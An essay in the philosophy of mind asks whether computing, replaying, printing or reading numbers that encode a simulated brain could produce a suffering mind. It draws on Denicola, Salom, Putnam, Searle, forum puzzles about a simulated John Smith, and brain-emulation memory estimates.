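# Could writing, reading or printing a number create a mind that suffers? The ethics of the possibility

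## How could a suffering mind be written as a number?

A computer simulating a brain would hold, at each moment, a long row of on/off values, which anyone can read as a whole number. A series of these numbers would record everything that happened in the simulation. Some writers have asked whether, if the simulated brain were in pain, that pain would depend on the computer, or whether writing, printing or reading the numbers could also cause it. The answer depends on what it takes to have an experience, which is a question in the philosophy of mind. The question also matters for ethics, because if any of these acts could cause pain, a person could hurt someone just by printing a file.

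An *experience* here means a state that there is something it is like to be in, such as tasting coffee or feeling the pain of a burnt hand. Philosophers also call this phenomenal consciousness, to distinguish it from being awake or intelligent. The *subject* is whoever or whatever has the experience. A *moral patient* is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A dog is a moral patient, unlike a car, so kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself. Most moral theories treat anything that can suffer as a moral patient, so if a stack of printed digits contained a subject in pain, people would probably owe that subject something.

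*Computationalism* is the view that having a mind, including experiences, consists in carrying out the right computation. It is closely related to functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does. For a functionalist, pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that makes a creature wince, complain and avoid whatever hurt it. This definition doesn't require nerve cells, so a machine could in principle be in the same state.

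Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two ways people might become non-biological. Machine parts could replace the brain bit by bit, or someone could scan the brain and load the result into a computer. The gradual route suggests an argument for computationalism. If a surgeon swapped a patient's neurons one at a time for chips that take in and send out the same signals, the patient would go on saying what she would have said anyway, including that her knee hurts, because the chips would drive her mouth just as the neurons did. It looks arbitrary to say that the pain stopped at any particular chip, and strange to say that it faded slowly without her ever noticing or mentioning it. If the pain never stops, then a computer is in pain at the end of the operation, and it is hard to see why a computer loaded from a scan could not be in pain too.

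In 1980, John Searle argued against computationalism by imagining a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to pass out in answer to the ones that come in. People outside take him for a fluent speaker, but he understands none of what he reads or writes. Searle concluded that following a program is never enough for understanding, or for having a mind. Other philosophers reject computationalism for different reasons. Dualists think experience is more than the physical workings of a brain. Identity theorists think pain is a certain kind of brain state, so a machine without that kind of state would feel no pain, whatever it computes.

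Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. Functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness, at 33%, with dualism at 22% and identity theory at 13%, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. On Searle's room, 67% said that it doesn't understand and 18% that it does. Asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 54% called it death and 27% survival. These last two results bear only loosely on the present question. The room question is about understanding, and a philosopher could think that uploading kills the original person but creates a conscious new one. Functionalism fell well short of a majority, and it is broader than computationalism, so the reasoning about numbers starts from a premise on which philosophers are divided.

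### A machine with three cells

A simple machine might have three cells in a row, each either on (1) or off (0). Its rule is "rotate left", which means that at every tick each cell takes the value of its right-hand neighbour, and the last cell takes the value the first one had. If the machine starts at 101, it goes to 011, then to 110, then back to 101.

Each state can be read as a binary number, with the cells worth 4, 2 and 1, which makes the three states 5, 3 and 6. Every state is a number from 0 to 7, so it takes one digit in base eight, and the whole history can be written as the base-eight number 536. In decimal, that is 5 × 64 + 3 × 8 + 6 = 350. The number 350 is therefore a complete record of what the machine did over those three moments.

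The rule can also be written as arithmetic. Rotating left is the same as doubling the number and then subtracting 7 if the result is above 7. Starting from 5, doubling gives 10, and subtracting 7 leaves 3. Next, 3 doubles to 6, and 6 doubles to 12, which becomes 5 after subtracting 7. Someone with a pencil can therefore do everything the machine does. *Running* the computation means producing each state from the one before by applying the rule, whether with cells or with a pencil.

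To recover the cells from 350, you need a *code*, a rule for which digits or physical conditions stand for which states of the computation. Codes are conventions, so the machine's builder could have written 0 for on and 1 for off. The same three moments would then have been 2, 4 and 1, or 161 in decimal. Even with its code, 350 doesn't determine the machine's rule. It fits "rotate left", but it also fits a machine that turns 5 into 3, turns 3 into 6 and switches every cell off from any other state. The two machines differ only in what they would have done from states that never came up, or in what they do next.

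A *state number* is the same kind of number for a brain. Its digits record the complete state of a simulated brain at one moment, or a series of such states. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an Oxford technical report on what copying a brain into software would require, gives the general form as x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where the next state is a function of the input from outside, I, and the present state, x(t). The toy machine is the case with no input. The report calls a model a simulation if it only gives the same outward results as the original, and an emulation if its internal rule is also the same, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states, which is what a code does. Philosophers writing about state numbers usually say "simulation" but mean an emulation, a model that goes through the brain's own steps.

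### How long the number would be

Nobody knows how much detail a simulated brain would need to have a mind, if it could have one at all. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore estimated the memory needed to simulate a human brain at several levels of detail. Some of their estimates are below, converted to decimal digits at eight bits per byte and about 0.3 digits per bit.

| What the simulation keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Decimal digits | Pages of 3,000 digits |
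|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 50 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Single neurons and their connections | 8,000 | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10¹² |
| Electrical state of small segments of each neuron | 10,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 8 × 10¹² |
| The same, with metabolic chemistry | 10⁶ | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Every molecule | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 7.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²³ |

To get a round figure, we can allow one bit for each of the 10¹⁵ connections that Sandberg and Bostrom assume. The state number for one instant then has 10¹⁵ bits, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ decimal digits. Printed at 3,000 digits a page, it would fill about 10¹¹ pages. Single-sided sheets a tenth of a millimetre thick would make a pile 10,000 kilometres high. A person reading ten digits a second without sleep would need about 950,000 years to finish it. At a thousand steps per second, the rate that Sandberg and Bostrom assume for a model of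 single neurons, ten minutes of simulated life would take 600,000 numbers of that length.

The estimates are from 2008, and later work has not settled which row of the table is right. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows which biological details matter. But people now run models of this size. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The full model needed at least 4,608 of the computer's nodes, each with 576 gigabytes of memory, or about 2.7 petabytes in total. The contents of that memory could be written in at most about 6 × 10¹⁵ decimal digits. This is about a third of the 2008 figure for single neurons, though Feng and colleagues assume a tenth as many connections.

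Feng and colleagues' model is far from a copy of anyone. Its neurons are very simple, the strengths of their connections come from a random distribution, and the connections never change, so the model cannot learn. The program can avoid storing the connections by regenerating them from a seed, a short starting value for a random-number generator, whenever they are needed to transmit a signal. In a test on 0.78% of the brain's regions, this cut memory use to 21.8% of the baseline. The length of a state number therefore depends partly on how much of the brain is written into the rule. This works only because the model's connections were random. A real person's connections carry her memories and did not come from a seed, so a simulation of her would have to store them in some form.

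Nobody will ever write such a number by hand, but a computer could store it in a file. El Capitan, a supercomputer that Zanichelli and colleagues use for comparison, has more than 5.4 petabytes of memory, enough to hold the entire CerebroSim state. Copying a state number from one machine to another would be expensive but otherwise unremarkable. The thought experiments use pen and paper anyway, because paper makes it obvious how little is happening.

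### From a running program to a number nobody writes

The software engineer Domenic Denicola set out the argument as a short series of steps in a blog essay, *Mathematical consciousness*, which he wrote after reading Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Each step looks like a small change to the one before, but adds a new assumption that Denicola doesn't always mention.

He begins with a detailed simulation of his own brain, running on a powerful enough computer, and grants that it would be conscious. He is not a dualist, and he is unimpressed by philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures physically identical to people that feel nothing. He assumes that computationalism is true and that the simulation has captured whatever matters. The program generates a series of very long numbers, each of them the contents of the computer's memory at one point in time. He then considers the series that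 covers ten simulated minutes.

Next he slows the computer down, so that the ten minutes take twenty. The simulated Denicola still has ten minutes of experience. His thoughts have slowed by the same factor as everything else in the simulation, so he can't tell that more time has passed outside. This assumes that experience depends on the order and content of the states, not on their pace by an outside clock. Most people who accepted the running simulation will accept this. Someone who ties experience to, say, the electrical rhythms of living tissue may object, but they already had reason to object to the running simulation. If running at half speed doesn't change the experience, then presumably neither does running at one state per year, with the computer sitting unchanged in between.

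Then Denicola replaces the simulating program with a simple one that reads the ten minutes of numbers off a disk and loads them into memory in the same order. He takes this to be functionally identical to the original, since the simulated mind can't tell whether a number came from the processor or from the disk. Treating this replay as equivalent assumes that the sequence of states is enough for a mind, however each state comes about. In the toy machine, the cells originally went from 011 to 110 because the rule was applied to their contents, but in a replay they go to 110 because the next entry in the file is 6. If someone changed the cells to 101 halfway through, the replay would still load the next number in the file.

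The appeal to what the simulated mind can tell is weaker here than it looks. The slowed simulation had a subject by agreement, so one could ask what he would notice. Whether the disk has a subject is still in dispute. Its inability to tell that it is a replay doesn't show that it has one, since a film of a man can't tell that it is a film either. The argument does show that no *report* in the replay would differ from the original, because the memory contents are the same. But a computationalist who thinks that computation consists of states producing one another can accept this and still deny that the disk version feels anything.

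Denicola next writes all the numbers on paper, in sequence, and asks whether the paper is conscious. It seems to him that it should be, since there is "nothing magical about transistors". Computationalists have to agree that the material makes no difference, because they hold that the right computation is enough for consciousness. But the step also assumes that an arrangement in space can stand in for a process in time. In the computer each state replaced the last, whereas on paper all the states sit side by side and don't change once written.

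It also matters that Denicola imagines someone copying numbers rather than calculating them. A person who worked out each new number from the one before, by applying the rule, would be running the simulation by hand, and computationalists could not easily deny this. Copying numbers that a computer has already worked out involves none of that calculation, though it could leave identical sheets of paper. Anyone who thinks the calculation can produce an experience and the copying can't is therefore attributing the experience to the writer's activity, which the pages only record.

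Denicola jokingly asks, "Does it make a difference how good my handwriting is?" and doesn't pursue the question, but it raises a real difficulty. If a badly drawn 3 could be an 8, the writer's intention, a reader's judgment, or an established code has to settle which it is. In a running computer, the circuits at least partly settle which digit a voltage represents, because a voltage that counts as a 1 has the effects of a 1. A mark on paper has no such effects until somebody reads it.

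After this he keeps only the first number. If the rules are deterministic, the state it encodes fixes every later state, for a whole simulated life as well as for the ten minutes. So if the full series was enough for experience, perhaps the first number is enough by itself. This assumes that, as far as experience is concerned, a state already contains whatever follows from it. Real brains also take in light and sound, the input I in Sandberg and Bostrom's formula, so the first number would have to include a simulated world or a recording of everything the person will see and hear.

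Denicola adds that he might have to write down the rules too, "although I'm not sure why". One reason is that a first state doesn't determine what follows without a rule. In the toy machine, a history that starts at 5 runs 5, 3, 6 under "rotate left" but 5, 6, 3 under "rotate right". So if a future mind is anywhere on the page, the page must contain inscriptions of both the first state and the rule (an *inscription* is a physical copy of a number, such as ink on paper or a file on a disk).

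The blog post *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* raises the same problem using Hashlife, a method for simulating grids of on/off cells that remembers patterns it has met before and uses them to jump many steps ahead at once. The toy machine allows the same shortcut. Its states repeat every three ticks, so anybody can work out that, starting from 101, it will be at 011 after three million and one ticks, without going through the ticks in between. Suppose a simulated world contained conscious creatures and the computer skipped a thousand years of their history. Either those years contained no experience, because nobody computed them, or they contained it anyway. The post points out that a jump straight to the end of the world differs from ordinary Hashlife only in degree, and suggests that setting up the initial conditions might be all that a simulation needs to be "real". One could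 equally conclude that the jump leaves the experiences out. Both conclusions are uncomfortable for people who thought that an efficient program and a slow one must be equivalent if they produce the same results.

In the final step nobody writes anything. Denicola says the number exists without ink, just as the number five would exist if there were no people to count, and so do the rules for developing it. He asks whether something is still conscious. Answering yes assumes *platonism about mathematics*, a view from outside the philosophy of mind that numbers and other mathematical objects exist whether or not anyone writes or thinks of them. It also assumes that this sort of existence is enough for experience. A platonist can reject the second assumption, since triangles exist in the same way but can't hold up a roof. The forum post *time panpsychism and substrate independence* argues in a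 similar way about cellular automata, grids of cells that follow a fixed local rule. It says it makes no difference whether anyone keeps the automaton running, because its later steps are "already there" as a matter of mathematics.

Denicola expects two reactions to the sequence, and thinks the more common one will be to treat it as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes a premise by deriving something absurd from it. On this reading, simulations aren't conscious. The forum post *consciousness of simulations and uploads a reductio* gives that conclusion in its title, and a commenter there makes a related objection. If the same experience goes with neurons, with transistors and with a man shuffling cards in Searle's room, the commenter argues, then the experience is not identical to any of these arrangements of matter, and the functionalist is unknowingly a kind of dualist.

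Denicola himself accepts the conclusion. He calls the chain of logic inescapable and takes it to show that the universe is a timeless mathematical structure. On this view, conscious beings exist because the structure contains them, and no computer is needed. He likes the view partly because it would explain why anything exists and why mathematics describes physics so well.

"Inescapable" is too strong. Someone can accept that the running simulation is conscious but deny that the version on disk is, because they think the states must produce one another. Or they can deny it only for the version on paper, because they think something must actually happen. Neither objection requires dualism or denying that a machine could suffer. A series of small steps isn't enough to decide whether either objection is well motivated.

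Even if Denicola is right that an experience goes with a state number, it doesn't follow that writing the number causes the experience. Denicola's conclusion counts against that claim, because if the unwritten number is enough, the pain exists before anyone writes the number down and remains after the page is destroyed. What people should do is a separate question. Someone nearly certain that ink feels nothing might still leave the file unprinted if she would lose nothing by it. A person convinced that the number already suffers might print it without hesitation, since keeping it off paper would spare nobody.

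## Does replaying, printing or reading a finished simulation repeat the experience?

"Writing a number" can mean several different acts, and most of them compute nothing about the brain. Suppose a computer has already simulated ten minutes of somebody's life and saved every state as a number. A person could ignore the file and work out each state by hand from the one before. She could also copy the saved states, store them, display them in order or read them. The three-cell machine, whose states were 5, 3 and 6, is small enough to show what each act involves.

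| Act | What happens | Does it work out one state from another? |
|---|---|---|
| Working out by hand | Someone doubles 5, subtracts 7 and writes 3, then doubles 3 and writes 6 | Yes |
| Copying or printing | Someone sees 5, 3, 6 on one sheet and writes 5, 3, 6 on another | No |
| Storing | The sheet lies in a drawer | No |
| Displaying in order | A screen shows 5, then 3, then 6 | No |
| Reading | Someone looks at the digits and recognises them | Only if she also does the arithmetic |

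A mistake shows the difference between calculating and copying. If the person doing the arithmetic writes 2 instead of 3, her next number will be 4, because she doubles what she wrote. A copyist who makes the same mistake writes 5, 2, 6. The 6 is still right because she copied it from the old sheet.

Photocopying is a computation in a sense, because the copier turns one set of marks into another by a rule. But it applies the same rule to a phone book, and the rule has nothing to do with brains. Getting the right digits by chance while computing something else doesn't seem to be enough to create an experience either. In an example from one forum discussion, a program calculating pi produces digits that describe three seconds of a tortured person's brain. The program computes throughout, but it never works out one brain state from another.

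### Working out a mind by hand

In Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue *A Conversation with Einstein's Brain* (1981), a reader runs a simulation of Einstein's brain using a book that records it, with a page for each neuron. Each page has numbers for which other neurons this one connects to and how much stimulation makes it fire. To talk to Einstein, the reader looks up which hearing neurons a spoken sentence would have set off. He then goes from page to page calculating which neurons fire next, until he gets to the ones that would have moved Einstein's mouth. He also changes the numbers as he goes, which stores a memory of the conversation in the book.

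Participants in another forum thread discussed a book that needs no calculation. Someone prints the successive states of a tortured person's brain and flicks through the pages like a flipbook. One participant complained that the torture was irrelevant and that the question should have been whether a flipbook could be conscious. Another answered that asking whether the flipbook matters morally at least gives people something to decide, whereas "conscious" is poorly specified. A third expected most people to base that decision on whether they thought the flipbook was conscious anyway.

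Computationalists can call the flipbook a mere record, but not Einstein's book while somebody is doing its calculations. Opponents of computationalism use cases like this against it. Vasco, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, reposted a version called the pen-and-paper argument from Computational Functionalism Debate, a website that collects arguments for and against digital consciousness. The argument starts from the assumption that some algorithm is conscious when a computer runs it. A person could carry out the same algorithm by hand, one matrix multiplication at a time, and if computationalism is true, the same experience would result. On that view, someone could produce the experience you are having this second by writing for a thousand years, and it would still feel like one second. Anyone who finds this unbelievable has a reason to reject computationalism.

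A thousand years is optimistic, given how long these numbers are. To finish in that time, about a million people would each have to write ten digits a second without a break and do the arithmetic instantly.

Computationalists can accept the conclusion and say that strange implications are not evidence that a theory is false, since modern physics has plenty of them. The website's reply is that they must then be equally tolerant of other theories. Many people dismiss panpsychism, the view that all matter has some form of experience, only because it seems strange. Computationalists could also add a condition, such as requiring the computation to be sufficiently concentrated in space and time. That would exclude the paper, but it is hard to say why concentration should matter, and part of computationalism's appeal was that it ignored such things.

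A commenter named Toby drew the opposite conclusion. If the brain obeys the known laws of physics, pen and paper could in principle simulate yours, with all your thoughts and opinions. Toby finds it harder to believe that the simulated person was never conscious than that paper could be conscious. Vasco objected that recording a brain at one bit for each of the smallest volumes physicists consider meaningful would take about 3 × 10¹⁰¹ bits, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. But nobody has shown that a mind depends on so much detail, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that describing every molecule in the brain would take about 10²⁷ digits. Toby also pointed out that the thought experiment already allowed unlimited paper.

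They also disagreed about slowness. Toby compared the slow calculation to a traveller on a very fast spaceship, whose brain runs slowly as measured from Earth but who notices no difference. Vasco replied that the traveller's brain runs at its normal speed in its own frame of reference, so relativity doesn't give an example of a brain that really runs slowly. Vasco seems right, but Denicola's argument for slow minds doesn't depend on relativity.

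Vasco resists mainly because digital computers consist of AND, OR and NOT operations, and he doesn't see how any set of these could be conscious. But it is about as hard to see how ions crossing cell membranes could produce a toothache, and apparently they do. He also thinks that hand calculation could match a computer step by step but could match a human brain only in its inputs and outputs. An emulation, however, would also match the brain's internal steps, so he would need to show that those steps leave out something that matters.

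### John Smith on disk

None of this shows whether copying a finished calculation repeats the experience. In 2013 a forum user posted a puzzle in five scenarios, which start with an obvious wrong and end with something that looks harmless. In the first, we take a real person, John Smith, off the street, scan his brain, torture him, and then restore his mind and body as though the torture had never happened. In the second, we scan him and simulate his brain being tortured for ten seconds, over and over. With the right hardware attached, we would hear the simulation screaming.

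The next scenario is a replay from disk, timestep by timestep, like the one Denicola imagined. The one after that is the same, except that we have encrypted every timestep and lost the key, which is short enough that only one decryption is possible. In the last scenario, we encrypt every timestep with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the data.

The poster was sure that torturing the real man was wrong and that the last scenario was harmless, since it amounts to "repeatedly writing random bytes to memory". So at least two neighbouring scenarios must differ morally, but the poster couldn't find a clear place to draw the line. The replay isn't wildly beyond what computers can do. With one byte for each of 120 trillion synapses at each timestep, and a thousand timesteps a second, the ten seconds would fill 1.2 million terabytes.

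The two encrypted versions raise a question about codes, namely what a key contributes. Many commenters thought the important difference came earlier, between the simulation and the replay. In their view, a computer must have simulated the torture to fill the disk, so somebody did something terrible, but loading the file again adds little or nothing to that wrong. If they are right, someone who finds the file could play it a thousand times without hurting anybody, and destroying it would not rescue anybody.

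*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends a functionalist view on which machines could be conscious, but denies that a static description or a movie of a brain is conscious. On this view, consciousness depends on whether a physical system has the right causal organisation inside it. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion about replays. Its example is a network of artificial neurons in a glass plate that exchange signals as light, so that a camera can film the whole computation. Playing the film goes through the same states, but according to the paper it doesn't attach the experience to the time and place of the showing. If it did, somebody could apparently bring about the experience by walking past a stationary strip of frames, since that also shows them in order.

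The poster objected to placing all the harm in the original run. A computer could choose at random, at every step, whether to calculate the next brain state or load a saved copy. It could also load half the brain and calculate the other half. The states in memory would be the same either way, and an outside observer couldn't tell which method the computer had used, so it seems odd for a moral difference to depend on the method.

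One commenter replied that if we can't tell whether a process causes torture, running it is like playing Russian roulette. This is a sensible attitude to the uncertainty, but it doesn't explain why calculating and loading should differ. Another reply was that if a stray cosmic ray changed one digit, the calculated simulation would develop differently from then on, while a replay would correct itself at the next frame. Even when nothing goes wrong, the processor does different work in the two cases. But it isn't obvious why these physical differences should decide whether anybody suffers.

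A different commenter was confident that any process that "computes all and only the states" of John's brain during the torture involves John being tortured, no matter how it represents the states or carries out the computation. The poster asked about a computer that alternated between simulating John and simulating someone called Richard. It would compute more than John's states, but surely that wouldn't make it harmless. The commenter said "and only" was there to keep the claim modest, because without it the claim would also cover a gigantic table of everything John might ever experience. Even the broader claim covers a replay only if loading a state counts as computing it. Asked about states that arose without any process computing them, the commenter had no idea what to say.

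Others, eventually including the poster, took the puzzle as evidence against computationalism. One of them asked what John should expect to feel if he knew how far down the list his enemies would go. Someone might care less and less about a brain as it became more heavily disguised, but it is hard to understand what it would mean to expect a pain less and less in the same way. A commenter on *time panpsychism and substrate independence* draws the less drastic conclusion that each move of this kind removes something that could matter. Simulating a brain removes its physics, merely reproducing its behaviour removes what it would have done in other circumstances, and not running it at all removes the events themselves.

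### Marks in the sand

In *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, Salom (2020), a physicist in Belgrade, argues that we cannot draw a line between calculating a simulation and copying it. He starts by assuming that classical physics can explain both the brain and consciousness. He argues that an android that behaves just like a human must then be conscious too, and so must an android in a simulated world. In his example, a simulated android called Data is strolling contentedly when a door slams on his finger.

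Speed doesn't matter, so Salom moves the simulation to a beach. A wooden machine moves along a row of Xs and Os in the sand, reading them by touch, smoothing some out and carving new ones according to a table of instructions. This is a Turing machine, a very simple computer that can do any calculation an ordinary computer can, given enough time and room to write. Salom then has it write each new state on a fresh row below the last, so it erases nothing. By the time Data has hurt his finger, the beach holds a complete record of the simulation.

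Suppose somebody returns the machine to the top without flattening the sand. It goes through the same motions, but every symbol it would have carved is already there. Salom argues that if Data's experiences happen again, a piece of wood feeling the marks and clicking its gears is enough to produce them. A blind man running his fingers over the rows should then produce them too, which would be magic. If the experiences don't happen again, moving the sand must be essential to producing them.

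To test this, Salom starts a new run further down the beach with a machine that only copies. It reads each symbol in the record of the earlier run and carves the same symbol below. The sand moves exactly as it would if the machine were calculating. Salom connects the two designs by a series of hybrids and argues that no step between them could make the experience disappear. He concludes that a brain working on classical principles can no more produce experience than writing a certain sequence of digits can. He thinks the starting assumption is probably false, not that writing digits hurts anybody, and he hopes that quantum mechanics can explain experience better.

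The wooden machine is less like the blind man than the comparison implies. Its gears turn according to the instructions, so it selects the right symbol at each place even though the symbol is already there. The blind man only feels the marks. To do what the machine does, he would have to work out what comes next.

The copying machine is harder to dismiss because it moves the sand in the same way as the calculating machine. But the calculating machine's marks depend on the row above, while the copying machine's depend on a row far up the beach. Smudging one symbol could therefore cause errors in later calculated rows, but not in later copied ones. Salom accepts that copying and calculating are different computations, but denies that the difference is physically real, because he thinks classical physics contains moving wood and sand but no computing. Yet which mark caused which is a physical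 fact, and a computationalist can base a theory on it.

In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, the neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) imagine the same experiment in a living brain. Someone records the firing of every neuron in a person's brain during a conscious experience, then plays the recording back into the same neurons. This replay has the right biological material as well as the right sequence of states, but it is an open question whether the person would have the experience again.

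Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, simulated a miniature version with five neurons and two inputs. Green light switched on both inputs and made all five neurons fire, whereas red or blue light made only one fire. The researchers recorded the response to green and replayed it using a simulated voltage clamp, a device that measures a neuron's voltage and injects current whenever it strays from a target. With no light, the clamp supplied the current that the inputs would have supplied, and the neurons fired as before. With green light on, the clamp injected no current, because the voltages already matched the recording. The neurons drove one another as usual, though they would have fired in the green pattern whatever colour the light had been.

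Gidon and his colleagues say that the replay degraded the computation even then, because it removed every alternative. If experience depends on the computation, an idle device would have changed the experience without changing the brain's activity. We can't learn what a person would feel from five simulated neurons, but the argument doesn't require those neurons to feel anything. The argument is a problem mainly for people who think experience requires counterfactual robustness. Someone who thinks experience requires only that the states produce one another can say that a person under the idle clamp feels what she normally would, and that she feels nothing when the replay completely overwrites her neurons.

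### Looking the answer up

Commenters on the John Smith puzzle also worried about lookup tables. One imagined finding an enormous table in space that lists, for every starting state of a brain, the state it would reach after any given period of torture. Does pointing a telescope at John's entry torture him? The commenter then imagined smaller tables, perhaps one for each large region of the brain, with someone matching up their results at short intervals, or one for each group of neurons, each neuron, or each logic gate. Using a table for every gate looks like ordinary computing done indirectly, so there seems to be no sharp line between retrieving an answer and calculating it.

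The three-cell machine has eight possible states, so a table listing the state that follows each one needs eight rows. A machine that looks up its present state in this table and changes to the state listed beside it is still running the computation, even though it never doubles or subtracts anything. If an error puts it in state 2 instead of 3, it goes to 4 next, as someone doing the arithmetic would. A replay would go on to the next number in the file regardless of the error. The table in space gives the result directly, so whoever consults it goes through none of the states in between.

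A similar table for a whole brain could not exist, because it would need a row for every possible state, and the number of rows would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ digits. We can still ask whether using one would cause an experience. The commenter guessed that with tables for a whole brain or large regions, the experience happens once, when the table is generated, and that looking up the result later adds nothing. With tables for neurons, some experience probably happens at every use.

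The argument about the surgeon who swaps neurons for chips is a reason to draw the line roughly there. It would apply unchanged if each neuron had its own table, because the neurons would still send one another signals. It doesn't apply if one table covers the whole brain, because no parts are left to affect one another. Vasco thinks even an infinitely large table that reproduced all of a person's behaviour would have practically no consciousness. Between one table per neuron and one for the whole brain, the parts get fewer and larger, and computationalism alone doesn't determine how many are needed for consciousness.

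### Checking a record

Participants in another forum discussion consider a book that lists every state of a torture simulation, each on its own page. One of them thinks that flipping through it no more creates torture than saying "2 + 2 = 4" creates the number 4. But to know that the book is accurate, its owner would have to work out each state from the one before and compare the result with the page. So if running the simulation is torture, checking the book seems to be torture too. The participant finds this absurd, because the torture would then depend on what people know, and one person might have checked the book when another hadn't.

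The issue is the arithmetic the checker does, not what she knows. If calculation causes pain, someone who did the same arithmetic out of boredom, with no doubts about the book, would cause just as much. Someone could also become confident in the book without doing any of the arithmetic, for example by comparing it digit by digit with a copy she trusts.

But checking a computation isn't quite the same as running it. A person running the three-cell machine works out 3 from 5 and then uses her own 3 to get 6. A checker also works out 3, but once she sees that the book agrees, she starts the next step from the book's 3. If the book had a misprint there, she would notice it, but her next calculation would still start from the misprint. Because none of her steps depends on her earlier results, she could check the pages in any order, or give each page to a different person and have them all work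 at the same time. The same is true of Salom's machine on its second trip down the beach, because it reads the marks it left on the first.

Whether checking repeats the experience therefore depends on whether an experience needs an unbroken chain of states, each causing the next, or only needs every step to happen somewhere. A computationalist who requires the chain can say that the checker hurts nobody. If separate steps are enough, a thousand proofreaders working independently could together cause a pain, and someone who checked only one page in a hundred would cause a fraction of it, or perhaps none.

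### A single state

A single state number has no steps, and pain seems to take time. A toothache throbs or persists, and even a steady ache goes with constant activity in the brain. At a thousand states per second, one state covers a thousandth of a second, and nothing happens within it. A forum commenter compares this to a frozen person, who doesn't feel frozen because she doesn't feel anything. Salom considers whether every row in the sand gives rise to a Data who lingers in that one instant, and rejects the idea as somewhat ridiculous.

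The number contains information about change. The voltages in a simulated neuron, together with the rule, determine whether the neuron is about to fire, and the simulated memory holds traces of the last few seconds. Similarly, a photograph of a speeding car can show blurred wheels and a speedometer at ninety, though nothing in the photograph is moving.

Whether someone is in pain at an instant could depend on what happens just before and after it, as a car's speed at an instant depends on where the car is just before and after. If so, an isolated state would contain no pain, even if a person with a toothache is in pain at every instant.

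In *questions about simulating consciousness*, the poster denies that a whole stack of printed states has experiences, because it doesn't seem as though the people on its pages could feel time. People who think the stack is conscious can answer as one commenter does: "That just means that our time isn't their time." This is at least coherent for a full series, because the order of the pages could serve as time for the people described on them. Hofstadter's dialogue makes a similar comparison with a gramophone record, whose grooves hold a whole piece of music at once, although a listener hears it note by note.

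This answer fails for a single page, because one state has no order that could serve as time for anyone. Anyone who thinks experience takes time must then either deny that the page is conscious or say, as Denicola does, that the later states somehow already belong to it because the rule determines them.

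## Does every number contain every mind under some code?

A page of digits records a brain state only under a code, and if any code is allowed, almost anything can record almost anything else. A *triviality argument* uses this freedom to show that, under a loose account of *implementation* (the relation a physical system has to a computation it really carries out), almost every object carries out almost every computation. If the right computation is enough for an experience, a rock would then have every possible experience, including the worst pains.

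### Finding a computation in a rock

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known version in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). He set out to prove that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. His proof assumes that an object is never in the same total state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it.

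Between 12:00 and 12:06, a rock passes through a series of conditions. We can call all those in the first minute s1, all those in the second s2, and so on up to s6. If we want the rock to implement an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, we can simply define A as "s1 or s3 or s5" and B as "s2 or s4 or s6".

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 |
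| Alternating automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Three-cell machine | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The rock now goes through ABABAB, as the automaton does. The last row shows that the same method works for the three-cell machine. If "s1 or s4" counts as 5, "s2 or s5" as 3 and "s3 or s6" as 6, the rock spent the same six minutes running "rotate left". Ten minutes of a simulated brain would need 600,000 different conditions, each lasting a millisecond, and a rock has more than enough. Depending on the definitions chosen, it would be a brain in agony or a brain enjoying a holiday.

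Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, tries to refute Putnam without relying on the objection that "s1 or s3 or s5" isn't a real state. That objection needs a line between natural and unnatural states. If having a mind is an objective matter, the line would have to be objective too, and Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw a suitable one. He also rejects the objection that A changes its meaning from minute to minute, because A covers the same set of physical conditions throughout and Putnam used the times only to pick them out.

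Putnam concluded that computation can't be the basis of the mind. He admitted that the proof doesn't extend to automata with inputs and outputs, since a rock doesn't respond to inputs as they do. For these he argued that any object with the right responses implements every automaton with those responses, whatever happens inside it. Chalmers gives the example of two machines that answer 0 to every number. One answers immediately, while the other first tests whether the number is prime. On Putnam's account, the first machine also implements the second one's computation. Having a mind would then depend only on behaviour, a conclusion functionalists had hoped to avoid.

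In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) reached a similar conclusion with much less proof. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because the movements of its molecules contain some pattern with the same structure as the program. A big enough wall, he argued, runs every program, including any that the brain runs. His main point was that a computer only needs parts that somebody can treat as 0s and 1s, and that somebody can treat anything that way. A carburettor, by contrast, has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody claims that you could make one out of pigeons.

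Searle thought a stricter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that the wall runs WordStar, for instance by requiring that the program's states cause one another or that people can control and reprogram the system. Zenil (2013), in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test*, makes programmability central, so that a thing computes to the extent that people can program it to behave in different ways. Searle didn't think any such restriction would make computation independent of an observer, because the molecules would still be symbols only for someone who treated them as symbols.

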